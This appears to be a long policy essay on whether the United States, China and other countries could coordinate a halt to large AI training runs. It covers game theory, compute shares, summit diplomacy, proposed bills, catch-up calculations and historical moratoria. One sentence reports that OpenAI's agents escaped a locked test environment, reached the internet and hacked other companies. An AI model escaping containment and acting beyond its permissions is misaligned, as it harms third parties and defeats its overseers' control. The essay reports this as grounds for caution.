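If Country B halts, Country A does better by halting too, since it gets 15 instead of zero. If Country B carries on, Country A should carry on as well, because halting alone would leave it 5 worse off and prevent nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither country wants to restart once both have halted, or to stop first while both are training. *Earth stewardship*, drawing on Barrett's work, describes a similar shift in climate policy, which would become a problem of coordination if each nation were willing to do its part as long as most others did.

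Country A needs to be confident enough that Country B will really halt. If it puts that probability at *p*, halting is worth 20*p* − 5 on average, which is positive when *p* is above 25%. That threshold is low, but it rises quickly with the number of capable countries. With five others, each deciding independently, Country A has to be about 76% sure of each one, and with ten it has to be 87% sure. A halt is therefore much easier to agree on while few countries can do large training runs, and every new data centre hub makes it harder.

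Governments may not see the situation this way. In the table, Country A gains nothing by carrying on alone. But if its leaders believe that being the only one still training would be worth 30, they will carry on whatever Country B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Some leaders do talk this way. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". An official who expects a superintelligence to obey whoever builds it will assign different payoffs to the same draft treaty than one who expects nobody to control it. This disagreement probably matters more to the prospects of a halt than any detail of its design.

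### Who could carry on

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. In a 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that American sites had roughly 75% of the total performance and Chinese sites 15%. The study covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the shares are approximate. They are also based on where the supercomputers are located, and American companies own many of the large sites in other countries.

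The remaining 10% is still a lot of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. If so, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. If that was 15% of the world total, the 10% held by countries other than the United States and China was equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s, enough for thirteen runs like Tarn's. Those chips were scattered across many countries and owners, so in practice they could have supported fewer runs.

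Some of these countries are building sites large enough for such runs. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would come close. In 2025, the Emirati company G42 and American partners including OpenAI announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with fifty times the capacity Tarn's run needs. Later that year, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. Nvidia also agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

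Fewer countries can make the chips than can host them:

| Step | Leading makers | China's own alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, Google and AMD (United States) | Huawei and several smaller companies |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, using older machines |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, which is behind the leaders |
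| The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands), with German optics | None known to be in commercial use |

The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell those machines to China, which is the main reason Chinese manufacturers have struggled to catch up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, because it wants to build up its own supply.

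Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate for one of China's largest AI data centres supports Bessent's view that China is behind. It put Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

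For a halt, though, the absolute size matters more than the gap. Epoch AI puts the largest known site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and 7% of that is about 105,000, slightly more than Tarn's run requires. China could therefore do a run of that size at a single site with Huawei's chips, even if every American chip in the country stopped working. It would have trouble keeping up with the frontier, but a halt that left China out would not stop runs like Tarn's.

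Taiwan presents a different difficulty because most governments do not recognise it as a state and Beijing opposes its joining treaties in its own right. Nuclear inspections are a precedent for getting around this. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, but international inspectors have checked its nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States.

### A treaty for every country

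A universal treaty would leave Tarn nowhere to go and would give every country a say in the rules. The nearest model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments began signing in 1968. It has about 190 parties, more than any other arms control treaty except the ban on chemical weapons. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for keeping the right to civilian nuclear technology.

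In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined as non-nuclear states and gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty is only one reason the number stayed low. American security guarantees made a bomb less necessary for countries such as Germany and Japan, and building one is expensive. But the treaty gave governments that wanted to abstain some assurance that their neighbours were doing the same.

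Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Sudan has not joined either, but its absence matters little because it has no nuclear weapons programme.

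Keeping the number of nuclear powers at nine instead of 25 was a great achievement because each additional one adds to the danger of war. But if a single new nuclear power had been enough to cause a catastrophe, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have failed by 1974, when India carried out its first test. If AI is a weakest-link problem of this kind, a treaty signed by 190 countries but not by four capable ones would offer little reassurance.

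A halt on AI training would also demand more of the strongest countries than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The treaty let the five leading powers keep their nuclear weapons, while a halt would apply first to the United States and China, where the largest training runs take place. Some major countries also took decades to join the treaty, with France and China joining in 1992 and Brazil in 1998.

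### A deal between the United States and China, with others joining later

The NPT began as a deal between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967, and the other countries then bargained over the text. MIRI's proposed treaty would also start with two rivals, the United States and China, leading a coalition that other countries join.

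A deal between these two would cover about 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's sample. It would also minimise the trust problem, since each government would at first have to trust only one other. The two could then bring in other countries more easily than anyone else could, since Washington already attaches conditions to the chips that data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf depend on.

Other countries might resent being told to stop by the two that are furthest ahead. India still objects to the NPT because it allows only some countries to have nuclear weapons, and France's AI Commission complained about American dominance even when the American rules bound only American companies. A halt would be easier to defend if it bound the two leaders at least as strictly as everyone else.

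The greater difficulty is getting the United States and China to agree. The side that is ahead worries that a halt would let the other catch up, and the side that is behind worries that a halt would keep it there permanently. Both fears are reasonable, but each applies to a different rule. Under an equal cap on the size of training runs, China could keep catching up until both countries reached the cap. A freeze on the number of chips each country owns would preserve the American lead. Negotiators could in principle combine the two, for example by setting a common cap on runs and letting China's stock of chips grow for a time, but US officials would have to defend that to Congress.

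### A coalition of middle powers

If neither the United States nor China is willing to halt training, other countries could try to impose limits on both. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in the strongest position to do so, because neither country can make the best AI chips without them. If they stopped supplying chipmaking machines, memory and finished chips, AI compute would grow much more slowly everywhere.

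Existing data centres would keep running, however, so a supply embargo would limit the growth of training runs over the next few years without stopping any that are possible today. It would also restrict inference, which a halt is not meant to affect, and deprive TSMC, Samsung and ASML of much of their income.

These countries are also poorly placed to resist American retaliation. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, and some of ASML's most important components come from its own factories in California. The US government has used its influence to make the Netherlands restrict sales to China. The Dutch government seems very unlikely to restrict sales to the United States unless a severe crisis has already changed many minds in Washington.

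The middle powers are more useful as partners. A deal between the United States and China would need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to control the supply of new chips, and Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to keep companies from renting chips elsewhere. Including the other countries that could host 100,000 chips, the group would have perhaps fifteen or twenty members. For a risk like loss of control, that looks like the smallest group that could work for now. A treaty among 190 countries would add legitimacy but stop few additional runs. A coalition without the United States would leave out most of the chips, and one without China would leave out a capable rival.

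### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Expectations for a halt were much lower. Shortly before the September summit, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. On the day Xi came to the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026, quoting Bloomberg).

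The September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which China and the US can alert each other to serious incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts saw value in working groups that might keep problems from escalating. Neither government explained what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that this was still unclear, and that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

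Lonergan argues that these arrangements are not arms control, because they limit nothing and include no verification or enforcement. She compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps Washington and Moscow took to reduce the risk of accidental war. The comparison seems right. In assurance-game terms, such measures may raise each side's estimate of *p*, the probability that the other would keep a promise, but neither side has yet made a promise about training.

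Before the November round, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, the leaders instead announced an agreement on military AI. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI and would not prevent anyone from training a model.

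Trump told NBC that he and Xi had also agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as adding, "We didn't get into the definition." The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control or suppress the technology. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened the rules on remote access to American chips. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that takes this view is far from treating a halt as an assurance game.

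### What Chinese officials and scholars say about a pause

Xi's public position is more favourable to international rules than Trump's. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. But human control is compatible with building ever more capable models, and Chinese officials have rejected the idea of slowing down.

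In September 2026, after the leaders of several American AI companies called for pacing AI development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "fearmongering". In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer attributes this response partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He doubts the position is permanent and thinks it may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

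In June 2026 Anthropic published a report that argued for having the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify one another's compliance. Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan University object in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that developers can train models secretly in private data centres, that several generations of models would appear while governments negotiated, and that a pause could never cover all of the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups. They also suspect Anthropic's motives, because it filed for a stock market listing three days before publishing the report.

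Their point about speed is serious, given how long nuclear negotiations took. The argument about thousands of developers is weaker. It is true of AI research in general, but very few start-ups or universities could assemble 100,000 chips, and those that rent them do so from a few cloud companies. Anthropic's motives have no bearing on whether a halt between governments would work.

Yao and colleagues also argue that companies' initiatives are unlikely to solve global safety problems without enforcement by states. They mean this as a criticism of Anthropic, but supporters of a treaty would agree. However, they doubt that any state would volunteer to restrict its own capabilities while its rivals press ahead. They are describing the bad outcome of the assurance game from inside one of the two countries that would have to escape it.

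If Singer is right that evidence of danger could change Beijing's position, the exchange of testing methods may be the most useful part of the dialogue. Chinese officials can easily dismiss warnings from an American company that is about to sell shares. They would find it harder to ignore the same result if their own laboratories produced it using a test that both governments accept. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

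## Deciding whether to stop before others agree

Trump and Xi may never negotiate over training runs, and if they do, the talks could take years. Country A has to decide what to do about Tarn in the meantime. It can wait until Country B is ready to stop its own company at the same time, stop Tarn now and then try to get Country B to follow, or let the run proceed and try to stay ahead. Americans argued for each of these options in 2026. Much of their disagreement is over how long a country would keep its lead if it stopped first.

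### Stopping only together

Most AI companies that want a slowdown want it to bind their rivals too. Anthropic's June report was the first explicit call by a leading developer for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. It argued that a single laboratory stopping would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation it wanted (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's own work had given it reason to worry about speed. Its model Claude was contributing more than 80% of new code, and in a survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it.

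The employees' statement of late July, "Pacing the Frontier", took a similar position. The signatories wanted Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They said one country's effort would not be enough because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. The signatories disagree with one another, as The Decoder points out, but people who want a ban can sign a request for tools alongside people who want only an emergency brake.

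A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. OpenAI also called for standards on when development should slow or stop.

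Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that we "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026) so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Even at that slower pace, he expected progress to keep feeling fast. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that by that evening Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

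In January, Amodei had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he could see no means of enforcement that would persuade them to stop. The first reason he gave in September for changing his mind was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Faster progress makes a slowdown more urgent, but it doesn't make Beijing more willing to join one. China's foreign ministry dismissed his appeal, so his January objection still stands.

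Others have proposed slower schedules or limits that rise in stages. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting research group, suggested delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its plan, which would slow research, make laboratories more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

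Companies have good reasons to want governments involved. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product can violate antitrust law, and a company that breaks a voluntary pact loses little except its reputation. But a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others slow down, so Tarn could endorse all of these statements and still start its run on schedule.

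### Stopping at home first

Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a pause by the leader would slow everyone. This is plausible because followers copy the leader's methods and train on its models' outputs, which Arbel and Tokson give as reasons against racing. A government that has already stopped its own companies is also easier to believe when it asks others to stop, so in the assurance game, a first move by Country A could make Country B think it more likely that Country A is sincere.

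The US government can act quickly against its own companies. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's too. Those orders applied to finished models, and training is harder to see from outside. Still, a government that can stop a company from selling a model has most of the legal powers it needs to stop the company from building the next one.

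Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced two bills that would start with restrictions in the United States. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres, including any site of more than 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Tarn could not build its 100-megawatt site, but it could still train in an existing data centre. The bill would therefore limit how far training can grow without stopping current runs.

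Its fourth section would require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. This addresses one route by which training could move abroad. If Tarn cancelled its order, the manufacturer could not ship the chips to Country B instead. The ban would also cover resale from one foreign country to another.

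The clause would be less effective at persuading other countries to join a halt. To qualify, a country would need laws that require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, keep household electricity bills from rising and ensure that data centres create union jobs. Congress has not passed such laws, so probably no country would qualify on the first day. Country B could ban every large training run on its soil and still be refused chips because of its labour rules. The bill also would not stop an American company from renting chips that are already abroad.

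The broad list of conditions reflects the sponsors' goals, many of which are national. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, Ocasio-Cortez cites surveillance, sexually explicit deepfakes and electricity prices as well as an existential threat. The United States could lower its own electricity prices without China's help, but to address the existential threat, the bill needs other countries' cooperation. The bill's findings weaken its case on that threat, because they list Hassabis and Amodei among the experts who favour a slowdown, and both men had made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too.

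In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. According to a summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls so that nobody builds superintelligence anywhere. The domestic ban would not wait for these measures. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on such agreements, and that Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi.

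Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. He said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument for compulsory rules, but it does not address what happens if China continues.

The bill may also reach much further than a halt on training. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of them is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors claimed in their own press release that existing models can do this, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already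 in use. If that reading is right, the United States would have to give up models it already has, and its lead with them, rather than stay at its present level while waiting for others.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

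### Not stopping

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bessent makes a more careful case for the same view, arguing that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, the world will get very powerful AI whatever Country A does, and Country A can only affect who builds it first.

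Others object that a halt would mean giving up benefits, even if every country joined. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, called a ban a "profound mistake" because better models could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices. Amodei takes this objection seriously, even though he wants to slow down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Hospitals and researchers could keep using existing models during a halt on training, but they would miss the further gains from better ones. That loss may be bearable for a year or two, but it grows the longer the halt lasts.

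The argument about less careful developers depends on two weak assumptions. The first is that the present leaders are careful enough for their lead to protect anyone, which Pachocki's assessment puts in doubt. If a government expects American companies to lose control of a superintelligence, it gains nothing by helping them build one first. The second is that a country that stops will soon fall behind, which is a quantitative question.

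### How long a lead would last

Suppose that the leading country freezes its training at the present level, and that its nearest rival has 10% of its compute. The rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After one year it has 25% of the leader's frozen level and after two years 62.5%, and it draws level about halfway through the third:

years to catch up = ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(yearly growth) = ln(10) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 2.5

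Here ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If better methods triple what the rival gets from each unit of compute every year, its effective compute grows 2.5 × 3, or 7.5-fold, a year. It then reaches 75% of the frozen level after one year and 100% about seven weeks later, or 1.1 years in total.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The calculation also assumes that the rival begins with methods as good as the leader's and can put its chips to work on a single run. Changing the growth rates shows how much depends on what the leader does besides stopping:

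| Rival starts with 10% of the leader's compute | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips only | 2.5× | none | 2.5 years |
| More chips and better methods | 2.5× | 3× | 1.1 years |
| Less to copy once the leader stops | 2.5× | 1.5× | 1.7 years |
| Leader restricts chip exports | 1.5× | 3× | 1.5 years |
| Less to copy and fewer chips | 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.8 years |

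If Elmore is right that followers depend on the leader, the lead might last 1.7 years instead of 1.1. An export clause like the one in the data centre bill could add about as much, and the two together could more than double the lead. Doubling the leader's initial advantage, so that the rival begins with 5% of its compute instead of 10%, adds only four months at 7.5-fold growth. A rival that begins with 20%, roughly China's compute as a share of US compute in Epoch AI's 2025 sample, catches up in under ten months.

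The same formula explains why Anthropic would not stop by itself. If the next company has 80% of Anthropic's effective compute and increases its own 7.5-fold a year, Anthropic's lead would last about six weeks. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States, so an American halt would leave far more time before others caught up than a halt by any one company.

For those 1.1 years, nobody would train a model beyond the leader's last one. The leader could use the time to study how its existing models behave, running them in large numbers because inference would remain legal. It could also fix software weaknesses that AI has learned to exploit. Brockman has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best AI can help defenders, and the halt would lengthen it. The leader could also develop ways to verify compliance with a treaty and try to negotiate one. But the statute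 of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three years to negotiate, longer than the lead lasts in any row of the table.

At the end of the period, the rival has the leader's old model, and the leader has a year of safety research and whatever chips it bought for inference. The rival moves ahead only if it keeps training while the leader still refuses to. So the claim that a pause gives the rival the lead is a strong objection to a halt the leader can't end, but a much weaker one if the leader can end it. Restarting might be slow, though, because Tarn's best researchers may have left, its investors may have moved their money, and the public may have come to like the halt.

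### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have twice tried to hold back a powerful new technique before any treaty required it. In the early 1970s, American biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In July 1974, eleven leading researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

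The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the most useful method, so the people with the biggest lead stopped first. The signatories also proposed an international meeting to decide what should follow. At that meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, about 150 people, mostly scientists, replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US government issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

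As far as anyone knows, every laboratory that openly did such work complied. That was easier than stopping Tarn would be, because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, public agencies paid for most of them, and nobody had yet built a business on the technique. The delay lasted seven months, and researchers knew from the start when they would meet to review it.

The moratorium had no effect on people who worked in secret. In the same period the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons programme that later engineered antibiotic resistance into dangerous bacteria, which was one of the things Berg's group had asked colleagues to put off. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference, and the other attendees had no way of knowing about the programme.

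### Germline editing before and after He Jiankui

Editing the genes of a human embryo changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass the changes on. CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing method, made this practical after 2012. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to use such edits in a pregnancy until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed, but they did not call for a moratorium. Many countries already prohibited the practice. China had guidelines against it, but they carried no clear criminal penalty.

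In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret with a small team. A few foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not report them. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him almost immediately, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, starting in 2021.

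Judged as a weakest-link problem, the norm against implanting edited embryos had failed, because one team was enough to break it. But it recovered better than many people expected. A third child was born from He Jiankui's project, but over the next seven years nobody else publicly announced such a birth. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. The world could tolerate one violation because three edited children endanger nobody else, so governments had time to punish the offender and tighten their laws. Supporters of an AI halt fear that a single training run could do harm that no later law could undo.

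Large training runs are harder to hide than He's experiment, which needed a fertility clinic and a few staff. Tarn's run needs 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts. Large runs also promise much larger profits. The two cases suggest that the leaders of a field can start a halt without a treaty and that most others will respect it for a while, especially when little money is at stake. Neither case gives much reason to think that professional restraint alone would hold back a government that wanted the technology badly enough.

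### Promises with conditions

Country A can pass a law that takes effect when Country B passes a matching one, instead of waiting for a treaty or stopping alone for good. In the assurance game, such a law removes the danger of halting while Country B carries on, as long as Country A can see what Country B is doing. Country A then no longer needs to be 25% sure that Country B will halt before it commits. The law is also a stronger commitment than the companies' statements, because it can bind Tarn on a known date.

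The condition that triggers a halt affects how soon it starts and which countries it includes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states before it enters into force, and three decades later it still has not done so. The Paris climate agreement needed any 55 countries that together produced 55% of the world's emissions, and it took less than a year. A halt that starts once countries with 90% of AI compute have joined would be quicker than one that requires a list of named countries. But it might leave out the one rival everybody worries about, so a halt meant to prevent loss of control probably needs to name at least the United States and China.

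A trigger can also be a sign of danger, for instance a model that can do AI research without human help. Governments that cannot agree to stop today may agree to stop if that happens. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits work this way, although developers already dispute how to measure them. The sign may appear too late, or training may continue while governments argue about whether they have seen it.

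An expiry date makes a halt easier to accept. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and business leaders called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, but no leading developer paused. After He Jiankui's announcement, scientists from seven countries proposed a moratorium on germline editing of perhaps five years. After that, any country could go its own way if it first gave public notice and consulted others. Sanders's data centre moratorium has no end date. It continues until Congress passes a law that expressly ends it, so a deadlocked Congress would keep it in force.

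The condition for resuming is the hardest to write. Tarn needs 90 days for its training run. If the rival's effective compute is growing 7.5-fold a year, it will be at about 60% of the frozen level 90 days before it catches up. To have a new model ready by the time the rival catches up, Country A would have to let Tarn restart as soon as the rival passed 60%, before it had equalled anything Tarn had already built. A cautious government would set the figure lower still, to allow for late or mistaken intelligence. But the lower the figure, the more easily one false alarm could end the halt, and Tarn would have a strong incentive to raise one.

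Nuclear testing shows how resumption can go wrong. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they were still negotiating a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 after preparing in secret, and two months later exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The Americans restarted within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but were much less prepared.

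In June 1963 President Kennedy made a narrower promise that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Within two months the three governments had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy could risk the promise because his government could detect a Soviet test in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away. Country A can use a satellite to find a large data centre in Country B, but not to tell whether the chips inside are training a model.

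## Writing one rule that holds in several languages and legal systems

Before Country A can ask how Country B is using its chips, the two countries have to agree on what is forbidden. Negotiators can describe it in words, such as "superintelligence" or "frontier model" (a loose term for the most capable models of the day), or they can set a numerical limit on computing operations or chips. Numerical limits are easier to apply and translate, but they match what people fear less closely than words do, and they cause more trouble than one might expect.

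### Words or numbers

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's proposal on the If Anyone Builds It book website, combines a definition of artificial superintelligence with fixed numerical limits. It defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No court could apply that test to a model before somebody built it, and by then it might be too late to prevent the destruction. The draft therefore presumes that a developer who exceeds the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor has to prove only the number of operations.

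Article IV of the draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP starts in its jurisdiction, including runs by companies, a member government must report it to a new international agency. The agency then has 30 days to respond or ask for more time. Tarn's planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 300 times the training limit, which Tarn would pass in about seven hours with 100,000 chips.

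A second limit applies to hardware. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a facility that the agency knows about and monitors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At the 40% efficiency assumed for Tarn, the largest cluster that escapes registration would need about five years to break the training limit:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

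10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

The same cluster could exceed the post-training limit in six months and would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 in 18 days. The hardware rule therefore protects the main ban well, but protects the lower limits much less.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, also combines a written definition with a numerical threshold. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A company can argue that its model lacks them, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The rules require testing and reporting for all the models they cover but don't ban them.

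American bills differ in how they define the AI systems they cover. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed a year later uses a list of traits instead.

| Text | Test | Consequence | What it would miss |
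|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | Ban | Better prompts and tools for a finished model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Testing and reporting | A model its developer never offers in the EU |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | More than 10^26 operations | Federal testing before release | A very efficient run of 9 × 10^25 |
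| Sanders and Casar's bill | Any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Ban | A dangerous trait that nobody has tested for |

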